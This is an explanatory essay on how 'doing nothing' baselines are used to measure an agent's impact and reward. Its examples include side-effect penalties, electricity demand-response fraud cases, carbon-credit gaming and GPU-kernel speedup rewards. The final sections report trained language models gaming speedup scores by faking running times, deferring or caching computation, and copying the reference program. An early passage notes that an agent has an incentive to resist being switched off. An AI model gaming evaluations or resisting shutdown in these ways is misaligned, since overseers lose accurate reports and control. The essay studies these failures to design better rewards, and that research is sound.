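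Lindner and colleagues raise three objections. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore other damage. Many tasks have no clear end. And an agent that keeps earning reward after it has finished has a reason to prevent people from switching it off.

Vika suggests another option for tasks with occasional rewards, in which the designer restarts the idle run each time the agent earns a reward. After the rescue, the idle run would begin with the vase off the belt, so the agent would have no reason to put it back. The agent would still have a reason to close the door on the way to the shop, because it earns nothing until it arrives.

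*Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) proposes a similar compromise based on time. The agent would choose a plan for a limited period and compare it with doing nothing over that period. This would encourage it to clean up after itself promptly, but not to reverse old changes that people have come to rely on.

All these repairs need some information about which changes the task is meant to produce. A simulation of inaction can't supply it, because the open door and the rescued vase are both just differences from the idle run. The objections show that putting this information in the task reward can be difficult, though it seems reasonable to expect the designer to do so, since somebody has to describe the task anyway.

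Krakovna and colleagues also tested a different way to use an idle run. Their agent earns extra reward for keeping possible future tasks achievable. Without a baseline, it took the sushi in every episode, because some of those tasks involved the sushi. It never took the sushi when they used an idle run as the baseline and counted only tasks that would also have been achievable after that run. With a small neural network in place of exact calculation, the baseline reduced how often the agent took the sushi from 0.64 to 0.05 times per episode. The network's agent still caused side effects in a puzzle with three boxes, leaving about one box per episode stuck with or without the baseline.

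Random events make it harder to compare the agent's run with an idle run. Krakovna and colleagues describe a person who walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The agent shouldn't interfere in those cases, but it shouldn't break the vase in the others. An average over idle runs can't distinguish these cases, so the idle run needs the same random events as the agent's run. Krakovna and colleagues don't know how to arrange this outside a simulator.

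### When inaction is dangerous

Doing nothing is harmless for a cleaning robot, but Lindner and colleagues point out that it can be disastrous for an agent that has to keep control of something, such as a car on a highway. The stepwise baseline is especially prone to this problem because every comparison starts with the car already moving. A baseline that idles from the start has the same problem if the agent takes over from a human driver in traffic.

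When doing nothing is dangerous, using it as the baseline understates other damage the agent does. If the agent is driving on a winding road, taking the null action at almost any moment leads to a crash. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* notes that the agent would then get no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway.

One reply is that the baseline is meant to represent what happens by default, even if the outcome is bad. Krakovna and colleagues use it this way so that the agent isn't held responsible for events it didn't cause. When a reader asked in the comments on Vika's post whether good and bad defaults should count differently, Vika answered that if nobody deploys the agent and someone dies in the meantime, the death isn't part of the agent's impact. This is convincing when the run starts before the agent has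 done anything, but weaker when the agent has already brought a car up to speed, because it would then be partly responsible for a crash.

The alternative is a policy that experts know to be safe, such as following the road or pulling over. Lindner and colleagues say designing one takes time and isn't always possible, and regard safe baselines for continuous control as an unsolved problem. Another commenter on Vika's post suggested training a "dumber" policy to represent normal behaviour. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a proposal by Kosoy for agents that can hand any decision to a human. The reference is the expected performance of an agent that always hands over the decision. In the L2RPN power-grid contest, part of the reference run for the 80-point mark was a simple agent that only reconnected lines, which worked somewhat like a safe policy.

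Sometimes there is no obvious null action, as *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) acknowledges. People can then agree on one. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) is about insuring software agents that make payments, send emails or change databases. It defines a side effect relative to a null action or to another action that the contract identifies as doing nothing. The change must also affect something listed in advance, and the agent must be unable to reverse it freely and immediately. Both parties then know what they are comparing with, although the agreement doesn't make the chosen action harmless.

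### When every action looks large

A comparison with inaction is also hard to interpret in a chaotic world, where tiny differences grow. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for an unpredictable voter on the day of a very close election. The voter gets apricots instead of biscuits and partly for that reason votes for the other candidate, who wins. The outcome is very different from that of the idle run, but it would be odd to call the breakfast a high-impact action.

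Their answer has two parts. First, they compare probabilities instead of single outcomes, so an effect that nobody could predict counts for little. Second, they ignore fine detail. The designer describes the world with millions or billions of varied measurements, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange. The penalty is

R = the largest difference, over all combinations of values V, between P(V | AI on) and P(V | AI off).

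The hope is that an AI couldn't take over the world without affecting many of these measurements, while making breakfast would barely change their probabilities.

Lindner and colleagues doubt that coarse measurements are enough, because chaos can show up in those too, such as in the weather in a particular place. A more capable agent can also predict more of the consequences of its actions, so more of those consequences count as impact. With a strong penalty, the agent may do nothing. If the designer weakens the penalty until the agent acts, it may no longer prevent real damage, because it doesn't distinguish between changing a breeze and causing a hurricane.

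Armstrong and Levinstein had a similar worry about the penalty's weight. A designer could start with a huge weight and reduce it gradually until the AI does something useful. But they warn that the range between doing nothing and doing something dangerous may be very narrow, or may not exist.

Later experiments used larger simulated worlds. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced computer-generated levels in which simple rules produce complicated patterns. According to *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020), SafeLife's measure of side effects averages the state of the world over several steps after the episode ends, because differences can keep growing after the agent has stopped. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* applied attainable utility to these levels with one automatically generated extra goal. This reduced side effects significantly while the agents still did well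 at their tasks, so the chaos in SafeLife didn't stop them from acting.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust the penalty's weight while the agent works. In every situation, the designer names one cautious baseline action, such as doing nothing or deferring to someone else. Several overseers, which can be weaker AI models or simple checks, score each action the agent considers. The penalty is the total amount by which their scores for an action differ from their scores for the baseline. The weight rises after a violation and falls slightly after a safe step.

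The designer chooses an acceptable rate of violations. At a target of 5%, each violation raises the weight 19 times as much as a safe step lowers it, so the two balance when one step in 20 is a violation. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run rate converges to the target or below, even if the situations are chosen to be difficult. In their tests on programming tasks and text-based games, the measured rates were close to the targets.

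This improves on guessing a fixed weight, but it still needs a good baseline. With a high enough weight, the agent always takes the baseline action, so the method can keep violations low only if that action is safe enough. For example, letting go of the wheel would not be a safe enough baseline for a car on a highway.

### When the agent earns the saving

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* distinguishes between a baseline, used to measure how much the agent has changed, and a reference value, used to judge how well it has performed. A reward for the saving L0 − L1 uses the idle run as a reference value, so the agent is not penalized merely for departing from that run.

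The problem of the rescued vase therefore disappears. If a broken vase counts as a loss of 1, the idle run, in which the vase breaks, has a loss of 1, and a successful rescue reduces the loss by 1. An agent that then puts the vase back to break loses that reduction, provided the designer counts the loss to the end. Closing the door on the way out is also not a problem, because it protects a vase and adds no loss.

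Rewarding savings can make interference worse. An impact penalty with an inaction baseline gives the agent no reason to stop things that would happen anyway, but a reward for savings does if they count as losses. Suppose foresters light a controlled burn that would clear 300 cells of undergrowth. An agent that puts it out is credited with saving 300 cells and gets a perfect normalised score. The idle run can't show that the foresters wanted those cells to burn, so the designer has to exclude them from the loss.

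The definition of "nothing" also determines which result scores zero. The table uses the earlier example of a fire that burns 2,000 cells if the robot never moves and 1,200 if it completes its plan. All the losses in the table are invented.

| What "doing nothing" means | Loss in the reference run | Saving | Normalised saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody deploys the robot, so the fire service sends a crew | 1,500 | 300 | 20% |
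| The robot stands still from the start | 2,000 | 800 | 40% |
| The robot stops halfway, with half its line dug | 1,700 | 500 | 29% |
| The robot follows a simple, trusted rule | 1,300 | 100 | 8% |

The starting state would be useless here. It has only one burning cell, so even an excellent firefighter would get a large negative score.

The same work earns between 8% and 40%, depending on the reference run. For training on this one fire, the three fixed reference runs are equivalent, because the L0 from each is the same for every policy. The run from the halfway point depends on what the robot has already done, and a baseline like this can let an agent gain reward from hazards it created. When there are many fires, the choice of reference run also affects how much weight each fire gets in a normalised reward, because a different null action can raise L0 more in some fires than in others.

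When the null action is unsafe, an agent can earn credit just for avoiding the damage that action would cause. Suppose the firefighter is an aircraft, and the null action is to leave the controls alone. The aircraft crashes and starts a second fire, which raises L0 from 2,000 to 2,500. An agent that circles without dropping any water would then be credited with saving 500 cells, or 20%. If the null action were to circle, the same behaviour would score zero. Readers therefore need to know what the aircraft did in the idle run to interpret a score of 20%.

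### Language models asked not to reason

Tests of language models provide a current example of a no-intervention run that wasn't really free of intervention. *Chain-of-thought* prompting means asking a model to work through a problem in writing before it answers. Researchers measure its benefit as the model's accuracy with written reasoning minus its accuracy when it answers directly, which serves as the no-intervention run.

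*Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026) examined 20 published comparisons of chain-of-thought with direct answering. In 16 of them, the model could still write out its reasoning in the "direct" condition. A no-intervention run has the same flaw if the agent can still intervene during it.

To find out how much this matters, they tested 29 open-weight models on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MATH-500, and on a set of logic and language tasks. Each model answered under three conditions:

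- with step-by-step reasoning
- with a request to give only the final answer, without any working
- with a forced answer, for which the researchers wrote the opening of the answer themselves and cut the model off after at most 16 tokens (a few words).

When asked for only the answer, the models still wrote more than 16 tokens in 43% of cases on each set of mathematics problems and in 32% on the other tasks. Another language model checked a sample for reasoning, and it agreed with human raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other. It found a reasoning step in 44% to 68% of the long answers, depending on the test, but in at most 1% of the short ones.

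The effect was largest for some of the best models. Qwen4-Max, a commercial model run with its reasoning mode off, gained 2.7 percentage points from chain-of-thought on MATH-500 compared with its requested answers, and 16.0 points compared with its forced answers. It had written long answers to 79% of the questions in the requested condition. If those answers already had the full benefit of reasoning, only the other 21% would show a gain, which comes to 0.21 × 16.0, or about 3.4 points, close to the measured 2.7.

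In the firefighting example, changing the fixed null action changes every agent's saving on a fire by the same amount. Here each model has its own baseline, and some models reason far more than others during it, so the choice of baseline can also change which model appears to gain more. It did so for 18% to 21% of model pairs, depending on the test. The forced baseline was also less sensitive to wording. On GSM8K, rephrasing the request for a final answer reversed the order of 13% of pairs under the requested baseline and 1% under the forced one.

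The choice also reversed the measured effect of another technique. Showing the models five example problems with answers but no working lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 5.67 points in the requested condition and raised it by 2.87 points in the forced one. The examples nearly stopped the models from reasoning unprompted, so part of the apparent harm came from losing that reasoning.

The forced answer isn't necessarily the right baseline. It comes closer to measuring what written reasoning contributes, but few people use a model that way. Ariel and colleagues considered a team that can use chain-of-thought for only a third of its models and would otherwise ask for a plain answer. Picking the models with the largest gains over forced answers lost the team 8.8 more points per chosen model on GSM8K, and 13.1 more on MATH-500, than picking by gains over requested answers. For this team, "doing nothing"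 means sending the request it would otherwise send, so the baseline includes any reasoning the model adds by itself.

The choice is harder to avoid with the newest models. Ariel and colleagues report that three leading developers have made reasoning the default in their flagship models and removed the option to turn it off. An evaluator who wants a direct answer from one of these models has to ask for one or write the opening of the answer for the model.

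## Can an agent gain by making the baseline worse?

An agent can gain by making the baseline worse if the reward credits it for removing a hazard but doesn't penalize it for creating the hazard. This can't happen with a fixed baseline, which the agent can't change. With an influenced baseline, whether the agent can gain depends on how far ahead the comparison extends and whether the agent can act before the comparison starts.

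### Full comparisons pay nothing for self-made hazards

Let W(s) be the loss that would follow if the agent did nothing from state s onward. With a stepwise inaction baseline and full rollouts, the reward for a step is the loss if the agent skips the latest action minus the loss if it takes it, with no further action in either case:

r = W(before) − [loss this step + W(after)],

where "before" and "after" are the states on either side of the action.

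Suppose the agent lights a slow fuse that will burn 10 cells unless somebody puts it out. This raises W from 0 to 10, so the reward is −10. When the agent puts the fuse out, W falls back to 0 and the reward is +10, so the two rewards cancel and the agent gains nothing.

The same is true of any sequence of actions. The state after one action is the state before the next, so the rewards telescope:

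r(1) + r(2) + … + r(T) = W(start) − loss during the run − W(end).

W(start) is L0. The loss during the run, plus whatever would still burn after the agent stops, is L1. The rewards therefore add up to L0 − L1, even though each comparison starts from a situation the agent has shaped. The sum is exact in a deterministic world. If random events affect the fire, W is an expected loss, and the sum equals the saving only on average.

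The reward can also be written as

r = −(loss this step) + [W(before) − W(after)].

The first part is a plain penalty for damage. Without discounting, the second part is potential-based shaping with Φ = −W, so it doesn't change which policies are best.

In their 1999 paper on shaping, Ng and colleagues mention an agent that was learning to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. It earned reward for getting closer and lost none for moving away, so it learned to ride in small circles near the start. In a standard textbook example, a robot vacuum cleaner earns reward for the dirt it picks up, so it can earn more by dumping the dirt on the floor and picking it up again. This cycle would earn no net reward if the robot lost as much for dumping dirt as it earned for picking it up.

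### Short comparisons can pay

Simulating two futures to the end at every step takes a lot of computation, so a designer may want to shorten the simulations. Suppose the comparison covers only the current step and the next two. The agent sets the fuse at step 0, and the 10 cells will burn at step 5.

| Step | Agent's action | Reward with full comparison | Reward with three-step comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
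| 0 | sets the fuse | −10 | 0 |
| 1–3 | waits | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | puts the fuse out | +10 | +10 |
| Total | | 0 | +10 |

At step 0 the comparison extends only to step 2, so the agent isn't penalized for creating the hazard. At step 4 the comparison extends to step 6, so the agent gets full credit for saving the cells. It can then set another fuse. In an episode of 100 steps, it could repeat the cycle 20 times and earn a reward of 200 on a map where nothing ever burns.

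The rewards no longer telescope because the comparison moves forward with the agent. Each time the agent takes a step, the comparison includes one more step of the idle future. The agent can earn reward by preventing the idle run's loss in that added step, but no earlier reward was reduced to account for that loss. Looking ten steps ahead would stop this particular cycle, but a fuse that burned for twelve steps would make it possible again.

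If full simulations take too much computation, a designer could use the same three-step forecast on both sides. The reward would then subtract the loss forecast for all three steps after the action, instead of only the two left in the original window. The sum telescopes again, because the agent loses 10 when the burning first enters the forecast and regains it when it puts the fuse out. But the agent would also lose reward when a natural hazard entered the forecast, and removing the hazard would only regain that reward. The total would therefore no longer be the saving L0 − L1, although it would still rank policies correctly if no hazard remained at the end.

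The incentive in the fuse example follows from the arithmetic, but we can't tell from that how often a learning agent would find such a cycle. Moghaddasi's firefighting agents did well with a one-step comparison, but they had no equivalent of the fuse, because their suppression couldn't make a fire worse. They could have let a fire keep burning to have more to put out later, but their low burn scores suggest they did little of this, if any.

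An agent can also exploit a comparison that starts late. If the designer starts the idle run at step 100, the agent can spend the first 99 steps making the situation worse and then earn reward for improving it. Programs that pay customers to reduce their electricity use have the same weakness, because the baseline comes from the customer's earlier use.

### Paying customers to use less electricity

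Grid operators often pay customers to use less electricity when supply is tight, a practice called *demand response*. The payment depends on how far the customer's use falls below a baseline, an estimate of what the customer would otherwise have used. Nobody can observe that amount, so operators usually estimate it from past use.

*Analysis and Evaluation of Baseline Manipulation in Demand Response Programs* (Wang and Tang, 2020) describes the most common method of setting a baseline. The operator averages the customer's use on the X highest-use days out of the last Y ordinary days. For weekdays, California's operator averages all of the last ten, New York's averages the highest five of ten, and PJM, which covers much of the eastern US, averages the highest four of five. The average leaves out *event days*, when the operator asks for reductions, because use on those days is unusually low.

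Overuse on an ordinary day therefore raises later payments. Suppose a customer pays $0.12 per kilowatt-hour (kWh), the baseline averages ten days, and one ordinary day counts toward the baseline for three event days. Using an extra kWh on that day raises the baseline by 0.1 kWh, so the customer is paid for an extra 0.3 kWh across the three events. At a rebate of $0.12 per kWh, this earns 3.6 cents, which is less than the 12 cents the extra kWh costs. But if the customer uses it to cool a room slightly and values that at 10 cents, the net cost is 2 cents, and the rebate more than covers it. At a rebate above $0.40 per kWh, the customer would profit even if the extra electricity were wasted.

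Wang and Tang model this as a decision process. The state consists of a record of the customer's use on the last Y ordinary days, whether today is an event day, and how much the customer values electricity today. The action is how much electricity to use. On an ordinary day, this amount replaces the oldest entry in the record, while an event day leaves the record unchanged. The payoff is the value of the electricity to the customer minus its price, plus any rebate.

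They prove that the customer's best plan is to use at least its natural amount on ordinary days and at most that amount on event days. They also show that the customer cuts its use on an event day only if its baseline is above a certain threshold, because below that the rebate is too small to make up for the inconvenience.

To estimate the size of the effect, they simulated many 93-day seasons from a year's meter readings for one apartment, with random noise added. They measured manipulation by how much the baseline rose, relative to natural use, when the customer planned around the rebates. With a retail price of $0.12 per kWh and a seven-day record, they compared rebates of $0.06, $0.12 and $0.18 per kWh. Higher rebates led to more manipulation. At $0.06, manipulation was fairly low when the baseline averaged at least the three highest days, and almost zero when the baseline averaged all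 seven.

When every day counted, the level of manipulation stayed about the same for averages of three to seven days. This fits the arithmetic above, since a longer average gives each day less weight but keeps it in the record for longer.

The simulated customers are programs that calculate the best plan from a known model, so the results show how much a customer could gain but not how households actually behave. Two cases from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates US wholesale electricity markets, show that companies have acted on the incentive.

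FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013) concerns a paper mill in Rumford, Maine, that normally generated almost all its own electricity. In July 2007, during the five days that set its baseline, the mill turned its generator down by 30 to 40 megawatts and bought replacement power from the grid, at an extra cost of $120,000. It then returned to normal generation and was paid as if it had cut its use of grid power. The mill offered a reduction every working day, and the market almost always accepted. Days with an accepted offer didn't count towards the baseline, so the inflated figure stayed in place for over six months.

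The mill received $2.84 million, more than 23 times what the scheme had cost it. The settlement included repayment and a $10 million penalty, but the company was bankrupt and FERC accepted $3.04 million in all. The company agreed to the facts without admitting or denying fraud.

A later case is even closer to the fuse example, because the company repeated the cycle. According to FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2024), Linde ran a plant in Indiana that separates air into oxygen, nitrogen and argon, and needs up to 330 megawatts. The regional operator calculated the plant's baseline using data from the previous 45 days. Linde worked out that seven days of high use would set its baseline for the next 38, during which it could run at a lower level and collect payments. From 2020 it also ran equipment solely to raise its baseline, and vented the separated gases.

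Linde agreed to repay $48.5 million and pay a penalty of $10.5 million, and the local utility that had handled the payments agreed to repay $7.7 million. Neither company admitted or denied the alleged violations.

### Limiting the adjustment, or asking the customer

An average of past days is often too low on a hot day, when people use more air conditioning. California's method therefore scales the ten-day average up or down according to the customer's use on the morning of the event. This makes the baseline more accurate for honest customers, but it also makes cheating faster. A factory that knows an event is coming can raise its baseline by running extra machines that morning.

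California caps the adjustment at 20%, so a factory with an average of 100 kWh can't raise its baseline above 120 kWh by using more electricity that morning. The cap limits the gain but doesn't remove it. It also makes the baseline too low for a customer with the same average who really would have used 140 kWh on a very hot day.

*Mechanism Design for Demand Response Programs* (Muthirayan, Kalathil and colleagues, 2017) proposes asking customers for their own baselines. Before each event, every customer reports how much they expect to use. The operator then picks some customers at random and pays them for using less than they reported. The others pay a penalty if they use less than they reported.

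Exaggerating is now a gamble. Suppose a customer reports 1 kWh too much. If the operator picks it, it receives the reward for a reduction it didn't make. If not, it must either pay the penalty or buy a kWh that it doesn't need. When the penalty is at least as high as the retail price, exaggeration doesn't pay as long as

chance of selection ≤ retail price / (reward + retail price).

With a retail price of $0.12 and a reward of $0.36, a customer's chance of being selected can be at most 0.12/0.48, or 25%. The operator therefore needs at least four times as many customers as it expects to use, which could be expensive. Muthirayan and colleagues' full result also requires a reward high enough that every selected customer gives up all its flexible use.

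The proof assumes that customers know exactly how much they will use, act rationally, and value every kWh equally up to a fixed limit. Muthirayan, Baeyens and colleagues (2019), in *A Minimal Incentive-based Demand Response Program With Self Reported Baseline Mechanism*, allow for uncertain use. They show that random selection and penalties can limit exaggeration and that, in their model, the reports estimate baselines better than California's average does. They admit that customers may get tired of reporting or may not know their own baselines, but expect automatic energy management systems to help.

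*Online Learning for Incentive-Based Demand Response* (Muthirayan and Khargonekar, 2023) avoids self-reports because of this problem and because they reveal private information. Instead, the operator varies the reward slightly in the early days and fits a line to each customer's response. Extending the line to a reward of zero estimates what the customer would use without payment. In their model, the operator's total extra cost over T days grows only as (log T)², even when customers try to influence the estimate. This again depends on customers responding to prices in the assumed way.

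A designer with a simulator can solve this more easily, by restarting the simulated fire from a state that the agent hasn't affected. The paper mill's baseline couldn't be fixed this way, because nobody can rerun July 2007 with the mill behaving normally.

### Credits for destroying waste gas

Factories that make the refrigerant HCFC-22 also produce HFC-23, a greenhouse gas that United Nations rules treated as 11,700 times as powerful as carbon dioxide. Under the Kyoto Protocol, a plant could earn one carbon credit for keeping the equivalent of one tonne of carbon dioxide out of the air, so burning one tonne of HFC-23 brought 11,700 credits. The baseline was the amount of HFC-23 the plant would have released if it had burned none. Operators could raise this baseline by making more refrigerant or running the process less efficiently, because both produced more HFC-23.

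The incentive was strong. Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests* puts the cost of destroying the gas at less than €1 per credit, while credits from projects in developing countries sold for over €24 at their peak in 2008.

Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin (2015), in *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?*, examined three projects in Russia that earned credits for burning HFC-23 and another powerful greenhouse gas, sulphur hexafluoride (SF₆). Two of the projects at first used safeguards against inflated baselines, but dropped them in June 2011, retroactive to January 2010. Their waste production jumped to unprecedented levels from the second quarter of 2011. The third project never had safeguards, and its waste production also rose well above historical levels once crediting began.

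Most of the increase came from producing more waste per tonne of product. At one plant, waste SF₆ was 2% of useful output before crediting and later rose to 16.9%, according to Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases*. Kollmuss and colleagues estimate that the projects received 28 to 33 million excess credits, or 66% to 79% of the credits issued to them without safeguards. The timing makes an innocent explanation unlikely, but it is only indirect evidence of the operators' intent.

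The extra gas did no direct harm as long as the plants burned it. But the plants earned credits for burning gas that they had created themselves. Yeo (2015) explains in *Russian industry paid to increase emissions under UN carbon credits scheme* that other countries could buy these credits instead of cutting their own emissions, and the buyers used them to justify real emissions.

The parallel scheme for developing countries, the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), had rules against this from early on. A panel working for the UN climate convention (UNFCCC) describes two limits. The first capped the refrigerant output eligible for credits at the plant's highest annual output in 2000–2004. The second capped the waste rate at 3% or the plant's lowest annual rate in an earlier period, whichever was lower.

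These caps limited how far a plant could inflate its baseline, but gave it no reason to produce less waste. *Perverse incentives under the CDM* found that plants produced significantly less HFC-23 in periods when they couldn't claim credits for it. Operators may also be tempted to inflate their baselines before the rules take effect. Carbon Pulse reports that a study by the research institute RFF found some plants had increased production during the period that set their baselines. Other plants had received too few credits, so the errors may have roughly cancelled out overall, but each plant would still have had an incentive to inflate its baseline.

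The CDM's board suspended the crediting method in 2010, and the European Union banned these credits from its emissions trading system starting in 2013, according to Carbon Market Watch's *HFC-23 saga continues* (2011). In 2011 a UN panel proposed lowering the cap on the waste rate to 1% or 1.4%. A UNFCCC panel text sets the cap at 1.0%, or 1.2% if the factory also destroys enough HFC-23 from production lines that can't earn credits.

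For 1,000 tonnes of refrigerant, lowering the cap from 3% to 1% reduces the largest possible baseline from 30 tonnes of HFC-23 to 10. Kollmuss and colleagues give a typical waste rate of 1.5% to 4%, so most plants would already be above a 1% cap. Their baseline would be fixed at the cap, and they would gain nothing by producing more HFC-23. But that baseline would be too low. A plant that naturally produces 2% would get credit for only half the gas it destroys.

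### When a language model provides its own baseline

A baseline can also come from the learner itself. Language models usually learn by predicting the next *token*, a word or part of a word, in ordinary text. *RLP* (Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to write a short thought before it predicts, and rewards the thought by how much it improves the prediction. The baseline is a prediction of the same token without a thought. Writing the thought is the intervention, so this baseline serves as the no-intervention run.

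The reward for a thought c is

r(c) = log p(next token | text, c) − log q(next token | text).

Here p is the probability that the model gives to the correct token after the thought, and q is the probability from a slowly updated copy of the model that doesn't think. If p is 0.5 and q is 0.25, the reward is log 2, about 0.69. If the copy got worse and q fell to 0.125, the reward for the same thought would be log 4, about 1.39.

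After each training step, the copy's parameters become 99.9% of their old values plus 0.1% of the model's current ones, so half of any lasting change in the model reaches the copy after about 700 steps. Hatamizadeh and colleagues argue that the improving model would move too far from a frozen copy for the comparison to be useful. They also argue that a copy with no delay would push the reward towards zero and "invite degenerate strategies". They describe the delay as a way to reduce reward hacking.

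The method did well in their tests. The table shows average scores on mathematics and science benchmarks for three versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter model, before and after the same further training.

| Version | Before further training | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 30.3 | 39.3 |
| Ordinary next-token training on the same text | 30.9 | 39.9 |
| RLP | 36.0 | 42.5 |

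Writing thoughts takes a lot of computation, so the RLP paper also compares RLP on 170 million tokens with ordinary training on 6 billion, which took about the same amount of computation. In this comparison, RLP averaged 43.4 and ordinary training 38.0. For a 12-billion-parameter model, RLP raised the average from 42.8 to 61.3, and a lead of about 3 points remained after further training.

These results are good evidence for rewarding useful thoughts, but they don't show whether the slow copy helped. The main experiments that compared settings varied the number of thoughts, their length and a penalty for drifting from the original model, but not the speed of the copy.

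In principle, a model could raise this reward by weakening its own baseline. If it became worse at predicting without a thought, the copy used as the baseline would slowly become worse too, and every thought would look more useful. This is an inference from the reward formula. Hatamizadeh and colleagues do not report a model doing this.

The published training rule also seems to remove the incentive. As in GRPO, the algorithm compares each thought's reward with the average for a group of thoughts about the same text. The copy's prediction is the same for every thought in the group, so it cancels out. For example, if two thoughts give the correct token log-probabilities of −0.7 and −1.1, and the copy gives −1.4, the rewards are 0.7 and 0.3, which are 0.2 above and below their average. If the copy were weaker and gave −2.4, the rewards would be 1.7 and 1.3, but the differences from the average,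 and therefore the update, would be the same.

If this reading of the formulas is right, freezing the copy or removing the delay wouldn't change what the model learns. The delay would affect only the reward the researchers see. Training the same model with copies that update at different speeds would be an easy way to test this.

A different training rule could bring back the incentive to make the baseline worse. If the designer used one network for both predictions and adjusted its parameters directly to increase the difference between their scores, worsening the prediction made without a thought would raise the reward. RLP avoids this by treating the reward as a fixed number and changing the model only through the thoughts it wrote.

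Researchers could also bring the incentive back by running many versions of the training and keeping the one with the highest average reward. That would favour versions whose baselines had weakened, even if no single update had pushed them that way. A baseline could weaken by accident, because RLP's training includes no separate reward for predicting well without a thought. Tracking the two log-probabilities separately would show whether a rising reward came from better thoughts or a worse baseline.

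## How have trained models cheated when scored against a reference run?

Language models rewarded for speeding up programs have cheated mainly by faking the running times of their own versions or by returning the original program. None of the research described below documents a model slowing down the original, although that would raise the score just as well.

The programs are *kernels*, which run on a graphics processor (GPU) and do one part of a neural network's arithmetic, such as multiplying two matrices. The model receives a working reference program, usually written with the software library PyTorch, and has to write a faster one that produces the same output. Its score depends on the *speedup*:

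speedup = running time of the reference / running time of the new program.

The reference serves as the no-intervention run because it shows how long the work takes if the model changes nothing. With running time as the loss, the speedup is L0/L1. Cutting the time from 10 milliseconds to 5 gives a speedup of 2 and a normalised saving of 50%. Unlike the saving, the speedup has no upper limit. If a faulty timer records 0.1 milliseconds instead of 5, the saving rises from 50% to 99%, while the speedup rises from 2 to 100.

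The evaluator also has to check that the new program is correct, normally by running both programs on the same random inputs and comparing their outputs.

### Faked running times

In *CUDA-L1*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on the 250 tasks of KernelBench, a widely used collection of kernel problems. To limit random noise, they gave each test its own GPU, ran both programs in random order for 30 minutes and used a median of the results.

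This didn't help when the timer missed some of the work. A GPU can work through several queues of instructions at once, but KernelBench timed only the main queue. Of the 250 generated programs, 82 (32.8%) put work in other queues, so the timer stopped before the work was done, producing an apparent 18-fold speedup.

The model also cheated by writing programs that returned a placeholder and did the calculation only when the correctness check read the values, after timing had ended. Other programs shrank the problem, or stored earlier outputs and reused them. The stored outputs were usually wrong for the new input, but a few were close enough to pass.

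Li and colleagues changed the timer to wait for every queue and required a finished output before the clock stopped. When a program's reward jumped, a second model inspected it, using the three most similar cases from a growing database of known cheats. They also capped unusually high rewards so that no single result, legitimate or not, could dominate training.

With these changes, the mean speedup was 3.12 and the median was 1.42. A few very large speedups, up to 120, raised the mean. The speedup also depended on the reference. On the 50 tasks that consist of whole neural networks, the mean was 2.96 against the original programs and 1.98 against versions that PyTorch's compiler had optimised.

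A huge speedup can be real. In one task, the reference multiplied a diagonal matrix (zero everywhere off the diagonal) by another matrix and included all the zeros in the calculation. The trained model's code skipped them and ran 64 times as fast.

In *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026), agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 wrote programs that stored their outputs and returned them in later rounds. In early runs on one kernel, this sometimes raised the reported speedup above 1,000×. The agents could edit only the kernel, not the test program or the reference, but the test program reused the same memory addresses for its inputs, which made stored outputs easy to look up. After Luo and colleagues banned reusing stored outputs, the final speedup for that kernel was 93×.

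For another kernel, they report a 1,101-fold speedup as genuine. The reference did a full calculation even for short inputs where the answer was trivial, and the new program skipped that calculation. An existing expert-written library was already 52 times as fast as the reference, so the new program was about 21 times as fast as that library. A cut-off at 1,000 would have rejected this legitimate program along with the fake one.

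### Handing back the reference

*Kevin* (Baronio, Marsella and colleagues, 2025) gave a correct program a reward of 0.3 plus its speedup over the reference, and an incorrect program nothing. In early experiments, a small model often just copied the reference, which scores about 1.3 because a copy is correct and has a speedup of about 1. Other programs made a broken attempt and ran the reference when it failed, or inherited the reference's code under a new name.

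Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, used a score that stays between 0 and 1. An incorrect program gets 0, and a correct one gets

1 / (1 + e^(−x)), where x = speedup − 0.8.

The table applies both formulas to some invented programs.

| Program | Score in *Kevin* | Score in the GPT-5 work |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | 0 | 0 |
| Genuine, half as fast as the baseline | 0.8 | 0.43 |
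| As fast as the baseline, such as a copy | 1.3 | 0.55 |
| Genuine, twice as fast | 2.3 | 0.77 |
| Faked 18-fold speedup | 18.3 | 1.00 |

The upper limit greatly reduces the reward for a faked time, but under both formulas a copy of the reference scores higher than an honest program that is correct but slow, and most honest programs were slow. Even after training, the *Kevin* model's attempts had an average speedup of only 0.40, counting failures as zero, although each attempt allowed eight rounds of revision. Returning the reference every time would have given a speedup of about 1. Tehrani and colleagues' trained model, given one attempt per problem, had a geometric mean speedup of 0.81 over PyTorch's compiler, so matching that baseline would have been an improvement too.

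The training algorithm makes the problem worse when genuine solutions are rare. Both the *Kevin* and CUDA-L1 projects used GRPO, which divides each score's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a model writes 16 programs, of which 15 are wrong and one is a copy. The average score is 0.08 and the standard deviation is 0.31, so the copy is 3.9 standard deviations above average. If a genuine program with a speedup of 2 replaced the copy, it would also be 3.9 standard deviations above average, because the division removes the difference between their scores. Training therefore pushes the model towards copying as strongly as it would towards a genuine solution.

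If 12 of the 16 programs were genuine with a speedup of 2, three were wrong and one was a copy, the average would be 1.81. The copy would now score below average, so training would discourage it.

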